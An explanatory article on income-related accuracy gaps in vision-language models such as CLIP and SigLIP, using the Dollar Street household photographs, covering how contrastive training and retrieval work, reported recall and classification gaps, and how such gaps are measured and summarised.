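# Why vision-language models retrieve images of low-income households less accurately

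## How image-text retrieval works and what the Dollar Street photographs record

Contrastive vision-language models are neural networks that score how well a photograph matches a piece of text. One of their main uses is searching images by description, which they do better for photographs of rich homes than of poor ones. Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from 63 countries, includes pictures of stoppered clay jugs in a cellar and a white electric appliance with a freezer on top. Both keep food cool and are labeled "refrigerator". CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, scored the jugs 0.19 and the appliance 0.26 as matches for "refrigerator", according to the University of Michigan's *Biases in large image-text AI model favor wealthier, Western perspectives*. The university's example includes three more "refrigerators": a wooden container on a dirt floor (0.20), bags of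 fish hanging from a clothes line (0.21) and a built-in electric model from a rich home (0.29). A search with a cut-off between 0.21 and 0.26 would return the two electric appliances and miss the other three.

Researchers have found the same pattern across thousands of photographs, but they disagree about the cause. The suspected causes are the objects themselves, the training data, the quality of the pictures and the labels. Judging between these explanations requires knowing where a number like 0.19 comes from and what the photographs and their labels record.

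### How the models learn to match images and text

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. The model consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a photograph into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into another list of the same length. Before training, these numbers carry no useful information. Training gives them some, in four steps that repeat many thousands of times:

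1. Draw a batch of image-text pairs. CLIP's batches held 32,768 of them.
2. Compute an embedding for every image and every text in the batch.
3. Score every image against every text. For a batch of that size this makes about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs.
4. Adjust both encoders slightly, so that the scores of real pairs rise and the scores of all other combinations fall.

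One sample caption in the CLIP paper is "Pepper the aussie pup". Training moves the caption's embedding closer to that of the dog's photograph and further from those of the other photographs in the batch. The method is called contrastive because it contrasts real caption-photograph pairs with mismatched ones.

The score in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For an image embedding x and a text embedding y,

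alignment score = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the direction in which each vector points. If embeddings had just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. The score can never exceed 1 or fall below −1.

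In CLIP's case, step 4 works like a multiple-choice test. For each image, the training program computes

exp(t × score of the true caption) / sum of exp(t × score) over all captions in the batch

where t is a scaling factor that the model learns along with everything else. Suppose a batch held only three captions, the true one scoring 0.30 and the others 0.20 and 0.10, and suppose t were 10. The true caption's share would then be 67%, and training would try to bring it closer to 100%. The program runs the same test in the other direction, asking which image belongs to each caption. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, kept this design but changed the loss: their model, SigLIP, treats each image-text combination as a separate yes-or-no question, where CLIP weighs it against all the others in the batch.

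Either way, training treats each caption as fitting only its own image in the batch. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false. If a batch contains two photographs of stoves, training pushes each away from the other's caption, though both captions may fit both pictures. With enough data, these errors mostly average out. In *No Filter*, a study of cultural diversity in these models, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) regard the loss as the only difference in principle between CLIP and SigLIP. But the released models also learned from different collections of web data, so their results can differ for reasons unrelated to the loss.

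The model learns what the word "refrigerator" means only from the pictures that people on the web have put next to it.

### From a topic to a ranked list

Searching requires no further training, which is why researchers call these uses "zero-shot". Web captions seldom consist of one word, so a bare noun makes a poor query, and Radford and colleagues recommend putting the label in a short sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." For the Dollar Street label "toilet" (labels are called "topics" in the dataset), *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023), the source of the refrigerator scores above, used "This is a photo of a toilet". The text encoder turns this prompt into an embedding, the image encoder turns each photograph in the collection into its own embedding, and the program sorts the photographs by their alignment scores with the prompt.

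The scores are hard to interpret on their own. Nwatu and colleagues note that LAION's creators, who assembled a very large collection of web images, used human judgements to choose 0.30 as the CLIP score above which an image counts as relevant to its text. None of the five refrigerators reaches 0.30, not even the built-in one from the rich home. Scores also differ between versions of CLIP. Photographs from the poorest group of homes average 0.233 with a small image encoder, ViT-B/32, and 0.321 with a much larger one, ViT-G/14. The larger model gives higher scores to photographs from all income groups, so the higher average does not mean that it serves the poorest homes well. Scores are informative only when compared within one model, and those are the only comparisons a ranking uses.

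A high score does not prove that the model has matched the whole topic, either. Some photographs from poor homes with the topic "get water" scored fairly well because a lake or a puddle was visible. Nwatu and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's tendency to respond to the separate words of a phrase, regardless of how the words relate to each other.

Retrieval, the task described so far, ranks many images against one text, while zero-shot classification ranks many possible labels for one image. To classify a photograph, the program writes a prompt for each label, scores the photograph against every prompt, and takes the label with the highest score as the model's guess. Both tasks calculate the scores in the same way. In retrieval, the photograph of clay jugs is ranked for "refrigerator" against every other photograph in the collection, including those of wardrobes and kitchen sinks. In classification,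 it counts as a success if "refrigerator" scores higher for that photograph than "cooking pots", "drinking water" and all the other labels. A photograph can succeed at one task and fail at the other, so retrieval and classification percentages are not interchangeable.

The usual measure for classification is top-k accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's k best guesses. If CLIP's first three guesses for the jugs were "cooking pots", "drinking water" and "refrigerator", the picture would count as wrong under top-1 accuracy and right under top-5. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP this way, using the Dollar Street topics as labels and top-5 accuracy as the measure. A shorter list of labels makes the task easier. Pouget and colleagues used 96 topics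 that have a counterpart in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 object categories, which left them with 21,536 photographs. Newer models are also tested on Dollar Street. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports zero-shot accuracy on it, along with the largest difference in accuracy between income levels.

Nwatu and colleagues measure retrieval performance by recall. For a topic with N correct photographs, they take the N highest-scoring images in the whole collection and count how many are correct. In information retrieval, this measure is called R-Precision. Because the number of images returned equals the number of correct images, precision (the share of returned images that are correct) equals recall (the share of correct images that are returned).

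Suppose a collection contains ten photographs of stoves, five from richer homes and five from poorer ones, among thousands of pictures of other things. The program ranks every picture by how well it matches "This is a photo of a stove" and keeps the top ten. Four are stoves from richer homes, one is a stove from a poorer home, and five are pictures of other things. The program has found 5 of the 10 stoves, so its recall is 50%. Recall is 80% for the richer homes (4 out of 5) and 20% for the poorer ones (1 out of 5), an income gap of 60 percentage points that the overall figure does not show.

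The list in this example had room for all ten stoves, so a perfect model would score 100% for both groups. The measure itself does not force a gap. For each missing stove, the list contains exactly one wrong image. Pictures of other things that scored higher as "stove" took the places of the four missing stoves from poorer homes; stoves from richer homes did not. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2024) applies the same procedure to a multilingual model that uses SigLIP's image encoder.

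An image counts as correct for a topic if it has that topic label in Dollar Street, even if a stranger would think it shows something else.

### What the photographs show

Anna Rosling Rönnlund invented Dollar Street to show how people live at different incomes, not to test computer models. She works at Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that fights misconceptions about global development. According to Gapminder's *Dollar Street*, she had spent 15 years turning public statistics into moving charts and concluded that charts made global trends understandable but not everyday life, so she decided to use photographs as data. Dollar Street presents the world's homes as if they stood on a single street, from the poorest on the left to the richest on the right, and visitors can look inside the homes that Gapminder has documented.

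Researchers use a version of the collection that Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues turned into a machine learning dataset in *The Dollar Street Dataset* (2022). It has 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries. Gapminder gave professional and volunteer photographers criteria for choosing families, based on demographic and health surveys. The photographers approached families directly, often with the help of a local "fixer" who gathered information about the household's consumption and way of life. They spent up to a day in each home, photographing a long list of objects and activities. The families signed a consent form and received no payment, though the photographer could offer a small gift such as a family portrait.

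Gapminder wanted the homes to represent everyday life, but *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022), the dataset's documentation, says this is difficult to verify. Coverage is uneven across countries. India has 4,704 images, the median country has 407, and Canada has 45, all from one household. A recall figure for "poor homes" therefore covers only the poor homes that photographers reached, which in some countries were very few.

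The collection is an unusual test because its topics record what objects are used for. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues give the example of a low-income home where people use their hands in place of a toothbrush, so a picture of a hand may carry two topics, "hand palm" and "toothbrush". Clay jugs are likewise labelled "refrigerator". Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, object that Dollar Street puts clay pots, cooler boxes and refrigerators under that one Western name. Whether such labels make a fair test is disputed.

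Sources disagree about who took the photographs, and it is unclear who labelled them. Gustafson and colleagues write that household members took and labelled the pictures, and that households uploaded them. Gapminder and the dataset paper both credit the pictures to photographers. Gapminder's account of the photography is safer because it ran the project, but neither it nor the dataset paper identifies who chose the labels.

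Nwatu and colleagues count 291 topics in the dataset, and Gaviria Rojas and colleagues count 289. The median topic has 110 images, and topics range from one image to 3,366 for "visit", which marks pictures of the home as a whole. "Refrigerator" has 344 images and "stove" has 445, so a search for stoves under the recall procedure keeps the 445 best-scoring images.

Some topics, such as "most loved item", "idols", "things I wish I had" and "next big thing you are planning to buy", are subjective, so the object photographed depends on the person who answers. A planned purchase can be a couch in one home and a cow in another, and no model could be expected to recognise the cow as a planned purchase. The 2023 study drops 19 subjective topics, which leaves 272, while the *Culture Affordance Atlas* study drops 21, which leaves 270. The studies therefore do not search exactly the same set, but the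 difference is too small to matter for overall results.

### What the income figure means

Every photograph is labeled with the monthly income of the home it came from, between $26.9 and $19,671. This "income" is Gapminder's estimate of what the household consumes, so it includes the value of any rice a family grows and eats itself. Gapminder expresses the total in US dollars at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, and divides it by the number of "adult equivalents" in the home.

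The last step adjusts for household size, because three people living together do not need three times the housing or electricity of one. Gapminder's *How the Household's Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated* counts the head of the household as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3. Two adults and a child therefore make 1.8 adult equivalents. If that family consumes $360 a month, Dollar Street records $200. Dividing by three would have given $120, low enough to move the family into a lower income group.

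The income figures are rough because each family reports its own income to the photographer, usually in a quick interview. Gapminder warns that the true figure could easily be 25% higher or lower, with larger errors among poorer households, whose economic transactions are less formal. A home recorded at $195 might belong anywhere from about $146 to $244. If these errors are random, they move homes between neighbouring income groups and make the groups more alike, so they are more likely to make a gap in accuracy between income groups look smaller than to create one.

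When a reported income looks wrong, Gapminder staff sometimes adjust it to match the possessions visible in the photographs, and a family with a car cannot be listed below $240 a month. The income figures therefore depend partly on the photographs. This correction systematically raises the listed incomes of homes with expensive, easily recognised possessions, which could slightly widen the measured gap in retrieval accuracy between richer and poorer households, though it was applied to only some households.

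For most comparisons, Nwatu and colleagues sort the images by income and cut them into four groups of roughly equal size:

| Quartile | Monthly income |
|---|---|
| Poor | $26.9 to $195 |
| Low-mid | $195.4 to $685 |
| Up-mid | $694 to $1,998 |
| Rich | $2,001 to $19,671 |

Each quartile is a quarter of the photographs, so "poor" does not mean the poorest quarter of humanity, and "rich" starts at a level of consumption that many households in wealthy countries would consider ordinary. Income is also correlated with region, with most of the European homes in the upper two quartiles.

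In their 2024 paper, Nwatu and colleagues give the upper limit of the poor quartile as $95, which is a misprint. Their next group still starts at $195.4, so homes between the two figures would belong to no group. The image counts also rule out $95. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues show about 5,900 images from homes at or below $100 a month and about 3,900 from homes between $100 and $200. Together these make up a quarter of the collection, as a quartile should, while images from homes below $95 would make up 15% at most. The 2024 paper groups the poor and low-mid quartiles as "lower-income images" and the other two as "higher-income images", which puts the dividing line at about $690 a month.

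## Evidence that lower-income images are retrieved less accurately

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) found an income gap in object recognition two years before CLIP appeared. It tested six systems on a smaller version of Dollar Street, with photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five of the systems were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a neural network trained only on public data. Each system classified a photograph by listing labels, and human annotators judged whether any of the first five matched the Dollar Street topic. All six systems did worse on poorer homes, and accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500.

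One of the paper's examples is a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labeled it as food, with guesses such as cheese, bread and burgers. For soap from a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, the guesses included "sink", "faucet" and "soap dispenser".

The paper's introduction reverses the main result by reporting an error rate about 10% lower for the poorest homes, which would mean that the systems recognized objects in those homes better. This is a slip, since the abstract, results and examples all point to lower accuracy. A more serious concern is that all the annotators were based in the United States and may have misjudged unfamiliar objects. DeVries and colleagues checked a sample of the judgements by eye and thought the effect was very small.

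These systems were conventional classifiers. CLIP learned from web captions instead, so the 2019 results could not show whether it would have the same problem.

### CLIP's alignment scores by income

In 2023, Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP with the ViT-B/32 image encoder to calculate an alignment score between each photograph and its topic, then compared the scores with household income.

The Spearman correlation between income and score was 0.35. It measures how closely the ranking of photographs by income matches their ranking by score, where 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite orders. Nwatu and colleagues call 0.35 a moderate association. Squaring it gives about 0.12, so income accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in the score ranks. Income therefore predicts the score of a single photograph poorly, although scores still differ clearly between large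 groups of photographs from different income levels.

Scores were especially low in the study's lowest income range, where about 75% of photographs scored below 0.25. Nwatu and colleagues estimate that around 20% of the world's population falls in that range.

They also averaged the scores within each income quartile and repeated the calculation with two larger image encoders:

| Quartile | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 |
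|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Low-mid | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| Up-mid | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| Rich | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

The poor quartile has the lowest average with all three encoders. The first two come from OpenAI, but ViT-G/14 was trained on LAION, so the pattern is not limited to OpenAI's training data.

Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the difference in average score between the poor and rich quartiles lies between the poor and low-mid quartiles, which meet at about $195 a month. Scores level off above about $700 a month. The up-mid and rich averages are equal for the two larger encoders, and the up-mid average is 0.001 higher for ViT-B/32.

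A small difference in average score, such as the 0.023 between poor and rich homes with ViT-B/32, can have a large effect on a search, because a search returns only the top of the ranking. Suppose a search returns only images that score above 0.28, and the scores in each income group follow a bell curve around the group's average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. With the real averages of 0.233 and 0.256, the search would return about 6% of the photographs from poor homes and about 21% of those from rich homes. The cut-off and the spread are invented, but whenever few images pass a cut-off, a small shift in the average greatly changes how many pass.

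The correlation and the averages both pool photographs of all topics, and some topics score higher than others regardless of income. If poor homes supplied more photographs of low-scoring topics, their average would be lower even if income itself had no effect on CLIP's scores. Comparing incomes within each topic avoids this problem.

### Recall by income and topic

Nwatu and colleagues made that comparison with recall, again using ViT-B/32. Across all topics combined, CLIP missed 86.5% of the images in the poor quartile, and the share it missed fell as income rose.

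The dataset has 199 topics with images from all four income quartiles. In 137 of them (68.8%), the up-mid and rich quartiles both had higher recall than both the poor and low-mid quartiles. If income made no difference, each of the six possible pairs of quartiles would be equally likely to have the two highest recalls, so up-mid and rich would be that pair in only about 33 topics. Some topics overlap, such as "pouring water" and "pouring drinking water", so the 137 topics are somewhat weaker evidence than 137 distinct topics would be.

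The size of the gap varies widely between topics. The table gives recall in percent for nine of the 137, with the difference between the rich and poor quartiles in percentage points:

| Topic | Poor | Low-mid | Up-mid | Rich | Rich minus poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing hands | 0.0 | 24.4 | 77.4 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Toilet paper | 7.3 | 36.7 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 79.2 |
| Stove/hob | 5.9 | 41.6 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
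| Wardrobe | 10.7 | 39.4 | 68.9 | 80.3 | 69.6 |
| Wall clock | 36.0 | 74.1 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 53.4 |
| Toothbrush | 17.0 | 37.3 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 47.4 |
| Hand palm | 48.3 | 58.2 | 76.6 | 86.0 | 37.7 |
| Get water | 2.0 | 8.3 | 21.9 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| Chickens | 60.5 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 6.2 |

A search for "toilet paper" finds most of the relevant photographs from rich homes but only about one in fourteen from poor homes. Income makes little difference in searches for chickens. Nwatu and colleagues link the wide gaps to topics whose objects look very different from home to home.

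"Get water" has a small gap because CLIP finds few of these images at any income. Visible lakes and puddles raised the scores of some photographs from poor homes, but recall in the poor quartile is still only 2%. A small gap can therefore reflect poor retrieval across all incomes as well as good retrieval.

Average scores level off at higher incomes, but not for every object. Recall for toothbrushes and wall clocks is about the same in the up-mid and rich quartiles, while recall for toilet paper rises another 16.6 points from the up-mid to the rich quartile.

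Some of the 62 topics that do not meet the criterion have their highest recall in the poor quartile, but others show little difference between income levels. For example, CLIP finds hairbrushes fairly well and drainage fairly badly at every income level.

Figures for the smallest topics deserve little weight. Recall for "turning heater on" is 0% in both lower quartiles, 44.4% in up-mid and 16.7% in rich. The last two figures would match finding four photographs out of nine and one out of six. In groups that small, a single photograph can change recall by more than ten points. The stronger evidence for the general pattern is the number of topics that show it and the results for larger topics, such as "stove".

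### Differences between countries

Nwatu and colleagues also calculated recall for each country and compared the ten highest with the ten lowest. Recall was up to 40% higher in the top ten than in the bottom ten. Seven of the bottom ten were African countries with low average incomes. The top ten were in the Americas, Europe and Asia, and most had high average incomes. Guatemala was the exception, with high recall despite a low average income.

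In this comparison, a country's "average income" is the mean income of its photographed homes. Some countries have only one or two of these homes, so a country's place in the ranking can depend on which families the photographers visited.

In 2019, DeVries and colleagues found a gap in classification too. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

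Income may not fully explain these differences, because poor and rich homes in Dollar Street tend to come from different parts of the world. Gustafson and colleagues divided incomes into low, medium and high, and found that 56% of low-income images come from Africa and none from Europe, while 6% of high-income images come from Africa. A model that had trouble with either African homes of every income or poor homes everywhere would therefore show both an income gap and a gap between Africa and Europe in this dataset. A supplementary analysis by DeVries and colleagues suggested that income has an effect beyond that of geography.

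### The gap in classification

Classification provides a second way to check CLIP because, unlike in retrieval, the result for one photograph does not depend on the others. Gustafson and colleagues tested classification by putting each topic into the 80 prompt templates from the original CLIP paper.

With the ViT-B/32 encoder, top-5 accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points from high-income to low-income homes. This drop cannot be compared directly with the recall figures because the task, measure and income groups all differ. But it shows that the gap is not merely a side effect of ranking photographs against each other.

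Models also have trouble with similar topics in both tasks. Gustafson and colleagues found that the widest gaps in classification accuracy were more than 50 points, mostly for kitchen and bathroom topics: dish racks, kitchen sinks, showers, shaving and toilet paper. In retrieval, "toilet" and "toilet paper" are among the ten topics whose recall varies most with income.

Gustafson and colleagues then tested five models that, unlike CLIP, do not match images to captions. These included convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining small local patterns, and transformers, which relate all parts of an image to each other. Some were trained on labeled images, while SEER was first trained on up to a billion unlabeled images. Most of the models lost a similar amount of accuracy on images of lower-income homes. BEiT, a transformer, was less accurate overall but had a similar gap.

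Models trained in other ways are also less accurate on images of lower-income households, as were the commercial systems of 2019, so contrastive training on captions cannot be the only cause.

### Newer models

The CLIP results describe a model from 2021. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports zero-shot classification results for a newer family of models, which Google DeepMind trained on a collection of 10 billion web images. The test uses the 96 Dollar Street topics that have ImageNet counterparts, and the paper defines "disparity" as the largest difference in accuracy between income levels.

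The disparity is between 28.1 and 33.3 percentage points for the SigLIP 2 models, and between 29.2 and 32.0 for the original English-language SigLIP models. The fairest comparison is between models of the same size that process images at the same resolution. The paper contains eight such pairs:

| Model size and resolution | Accuracy, SigLIP | Accuracy, SigLIP 2 | Disparity, SigLIP | Disparity, SigLIP 2 |
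|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, 224 pixels | 50.1 | 53.4 | 31.2 | 31.0 |
| B/16, 256 pixels | 50.3 | 54.2 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| B/16, 384 pixels | 51.5 | 54.8 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| B/16, 512 pixels | 51.3 | 54.9 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| L/16, 256 pixels | 52.1 | 55.2 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| L/16, 384 pixels | 52.9 | 55.4 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| So400m/14, 224 pixels | 55.1 | 55.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
| So400m/14, 384 pixels | 56.3 | 56.6 | 29.2 | 28.1 |

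SigLIP 2 has the smaller disparity in every pair, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The paper describes this as "very minor benefits, or no benefits". The eight pairs are also weaker evidence than eight separate experiments, because Google DeepMind made the different resolutions of each SigLIP 2 model by branching off late in a single training run. The table effectively compares three model sizes.

The improvement is larger when SigLIP 2 is compared with mSigLIP, a multilingual version of the original model. At the same model size and resolution, the disparity is 31.6 points for mSigLIP and 28.4 points for SigLIP 2.

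Model size appears to matter more than the new training method. Within the SigLIP 2 family, the disparity falls from 33.3 points for the smallest vision encoder (B/32, with 86 million parameters) to 28.1 points for the largest (g, with a billion), so most of the gap remains. The L/16 models are larger than the B/16 models, but their disparities are not consistently smaller.

The same models improved much more on other measures of fairness and geography. The developers had filtered the training data to reduce social biases, including those involving gender. One of their tests measures how far a model departs from an even split when it associates random objects with men or women, and for the L/16 model at 256 pixels, this gap shrank from 35.5 to 7.3 points. The model's accuracy at identifying a photograph's region, given ten examples per region, also rose from 36.2% to 44.4% on GeoDE, a collection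 of photographs of objects from around the world. Its income disparity fell by only 0.9 points, so progress on gender bias or geographical knowledge evidently does not carry over to household income by itself.

All these SigLIP 2 income figures are for classification. The paper also tests retrieval, but on datasets that do not record household income, so it does not show how many photographs from poor homes a SigLIP 2 search would miss.

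Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, approach the question from another side: do better models have smaller income gaps? Their 27 models are conventional ImageNet classifiers, so the results apply only indirectly to CLIP and SigLIP. The study proposes a score that predicts how well a model will cope with unfamiliar images:

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference between outputs for two images of the same class) / (average squared difference between outputs for two images of different classes)

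The score is high when a model responds similarly to two different pictures of a chair but differently to pictures of a chair and a dog. Models with higher scores were generally more accurate on Dollar Street, with a Spearman correlation of 0.940 across the 27 models.

Better models retrieved images from all income groups more accurately, but accuracy rose by more percentage points for higher-income homes, so the absolute income gap was larger. The correlation between a model's STAMP score and its income gap was 0.752.

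The relative gap can stay the same while the absolute gap grows. Suppose one model correctly classifies 40% of higher-income images and 30% of lower-income images, and a better model manages 60% and 45%. The absolute gap grows from 10 to 15 points, but in both cases accuracy for lower-income images is three-quarters of that for higher-income images. Mahbub and Biswas found no statistically significant link between the STAMP score and the relative gap, and they conclude that the relative gap is stable across models. But their correlation of −0.378 narrowly misses the usual significance threshold, which is a magnitude of about 0.38 for 27 models. The data are equally compatible with a modest tendency for better models to have smaller relative gaps.

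The choice of homes is a more important limitation. The study used 1,600 Dollar Street images from households living on $210 to $1,841 a month, a range that falls entirely within the low-mid and up-mid quartiles of Nwatu and colleagues. The test therefore excludes the poor and rich quartiles, including the households below $195 a month, where CLIP's scores drop most. The homes Mahbub and Biswas call low-income are not the poorest in Dollar Street, and the absolute gap could behave differently if the poorest were included.

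This may be one reason their result differs from that in *SigLIP 2*, where the largest and most accurate models have some of the smallest gaps in percentage points. The models and images also differ, so neither result refutes the other. In both, the better models still have a substantial gap.

The disparity of 28 to 33 points applies only to contrastive models, which score a picture against a given text. Neither study measures the income gap in generative vision-language models, which write text about a picture. Developers often use a contrastive image encoder as the visual part of a generative model. *SigLIP 2* tests such combinations on answering questions, writing captions and reading documents, but does not break down the results by household income. A generative model could inherit the encoder's gap, or its language component could partly compensate by using other clues in the picture.

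## How the income gap is measured and reported

Papers can report the same income gap as a difference of 0.023 in average alignment score, a search that misses 86.5% of photographs from poor homes, or a drop of 25.7 percentage points in top-5 accuracy. These figures have no common scale, and a model can look better or worse depending on which one a paper reports.

### What each measure captures

Alignment scores are the most direct measure, but neither the scores nor the differences between them can be compared across models. The difference in score between rich and poor homes is 0.023 for ViT-B/32 and 0.042 for ViT-G/14, but this doesn't show that the larger model has a wider gap, because its scores may also be more spread out.

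Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the scores would put both models on one scale. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of this kind to test whether models associate faces of different races and genders with pleasant or unpleasant words, and compares the results with what the models retrieve. The average correlation across 114 analyses was 0.83, so associations between embeddings usually predicted search results well. That figure may not hold for household objects, because a picture's rank also depends on how the other pictures score. A photograph of clay jugs that scores 0.19 for "refrigerator" comes first if every other picture scores 0.18, and last if they all score 0.20.

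Recall for poor homes depends partly on photographs from rich homes, because every wrong image on the list takes the place of a correct one. Suppose stoves in poor homes score 0.22 and everything else in those homes scores below 0.20, while dishwashers and sinks in rich homes score 0.23. A search of the poor homes alone would find every stove, but a search of the whole collection could miss them all. Nwatu and colleagues searched the whole collection, which is the right test for a worldwide image search but could overstate the problem for an archive of rural households, for example. Repeating the search within each income quartile would show how much of the gap comes from competition between images from different quartiles.

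Overlapping topics cause another kind of error. Dollar Street has both "spices" and "adding spices to food while cooking", so a photograph with only the second label counts as wrong when it ranks high for the first, even if it shows spices. Researchers can partly correct for this in classification. In *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022) merged copies of photographs that appeared under different labels, which reduced 16,073 images to 15,222. They then counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of a photograph's labels. This may raise measured accuracy more for poor homes, if objects there more often serve several purposes and so carry several labels.

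For classification, the size of the gap also depends on how many guesses the model gets. A model with as many guesses as there are labels would score 100% for every home, so there would be no gap. Gustafson and colleagues use top-5 accuracy, Mahbub and Biswas use top-1, and DeVries and colleagues had human judges decide which guesses counted as correct, so their gaps are not comparable even where the photographs are the same. None of these measures corrects for wrong labels.

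### Summarizing the gap in one number

Most papers reduce the results for several income groups to a single figure, and the choice of figure can reverse a ranking. Here are three invented systems, with accuracy in percent:

| System | Poor | Rich | Difference | Accuracy ratio (poor ÷ rich) | Error ratio (poor ÷ rich) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 30 |
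| B | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 20 |
| C | 35 | 65 | 30 | 0.54 | 1.86 | 35 |

B has the smallest difference in accuracy between rich and poor homes, but it is the worst system for both. Damaging C could produce a similar result, and some rewordings of a search query do narrow the income gap by lowering recall. C looks slightly more equal than the other systems when measured by the ratio of accuracies, but the most unequal when measured by the ratio of error rates, which are 65% for poor homes and 35% for rich ones. A ratio can't be interpreted without knowing whether it compares accuracies or errors.

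Worst-group accuracy favors C, which is what a user in a poor home would choose. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (a 2022 paper) writes it as

worst-group accuracy = min A_g over all groups g

where A_g is the accuracy for group g. It can't reward a system for getting worse at serving the rich. It ignores every other group, however, so a system with 35% for both groups would tie with C. It is also only as reliable as the estimate for that one group, which may contain few homes. Printing it next to the overall average fixes the first problem but not the second.

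To find the topics where recall varies most with income, Nwatu and colleagues used the standard deviation of recall across the four income quartiles. For "toilet paper", one of the most uneven topics, it is about 30 points. The standard deviation doesn't show whether recall is higher for rich or poor homes, so the direction needs to be stated alongside it.

A correlation shows the direction of the income gap but not its size. If each extra dollar of income raised a photograph's score by the same tiny amount, the correlation would be 1 even if no search results changed. The correlation of 0.35 between income and CLIP's scores therefore can't be converted into a number of missed images. Some correlations are calculated across models and measure how well a score predicts the models' accuracy, not how accurate they are. For example, Mahbub and Biswas found that their STAMP score ranks models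 more accurately for higher-income homes (0.873) than for lower-income ones (0.777).

A regression slope measures the income gap without dividing homes into groups. If accuracy rose by 4 points with each doubling of income, a home on $3,200 a month would score 24 points higher than one on $50, since the incomes are six doublings apart. But a single slope assumes that accuracy rises steadily with each doubling. CLIP's average scores level off above about $700, so the slope would understate the effect of income among poor homes and overstate it among rich ones.

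### Choosing income groups

Studies that do use groups draw the lines in very different places:

| Study | How it forms groups | Lowest group, monthly income | Highest group, monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVries and colleagues | Equal numbers of images | Below $50 | Above $3,500 |
| Goyal and colleagues | Rounded logarithm of income | $27 to $90 | $1,700 to $10,000 |
| Nwatu and colleagues | Quartiles of images | $26.9 to $195 | $2,001 to $19,671 |

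Nwatu and colleagues classify a home on $150 a month as "poor", while Goyal and colleagues classify it as "medium". The medium group in Goyal and colleagues' study extends to about $1,700 a month and contains 177 of the 289 homes. Gustafson and colleagues follow the same procedure. Narrow groups at the extremes tend to produce a larger gap because the homes compared are further apart in income, but they also leave fewer homes for estimating the gap.

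The number of groups also affects the measured gap, especially when a paper reports the largest difference between any two groups, as *SigLIP 2* does. If income had no effect and each group's estimate had a standard error of 3 points, the highest and lowest estimates would still differ on average by about 3 points with two groups, 6 with four and 9 with ten. Chance alone could hardly produce the gaps of 28 to 33 points in *SigLIP 2*, but it could easily produce a one-point difference between two models' gaps.

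Even well-chosen income groups may contain different mixtures of topics, which can create a gap in overall accuracy. For example, a model might recognize 80% of chickens and 40% of light sources in both poor and rich homes. If chickens made up a quarter of the photographs from poor homes and three-quarters of those from rich homes, and light sources made up the rest, overall accuracy would be 50% for poor homes and 70% for rich homes. Calculating accuracy for each topic and then averaging with the same weights for every group removes this effect. In this example, equal weights would give 60% for both groups.

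*MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of written geography questions, makes this adjustment by question type. When given the relevant facts with each question, all nine models were more accurate about high-income regions than low-income ones, but eight were most accurate about middle-income regions, which a comparison of only the high- and low-income regions would not show.

### Photographs from the same home

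Goyal and colleagues' data has about 53 photographs per home. Pictures from one home tend to share the same walls, light and camera, so 53 of them contain less information than 53 pictures from different homes. The usual formula for a confidence interval treats every photograph as independent, so the interval it gives is too narrow.

The standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)r

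where m is the number of photographs per home and r measures how strongly results within a home resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Even a weak resemblance matters. With m = 53 and an invented r of 0.05, the variance is 3.6 times as large and the interval 1.9 times as wide. For a group of 62 homes, which is the size of Goyal and colleagues' low-income group, an accuracy of about 67% would have a margin of error of roughly 3 points instead of 1.6.

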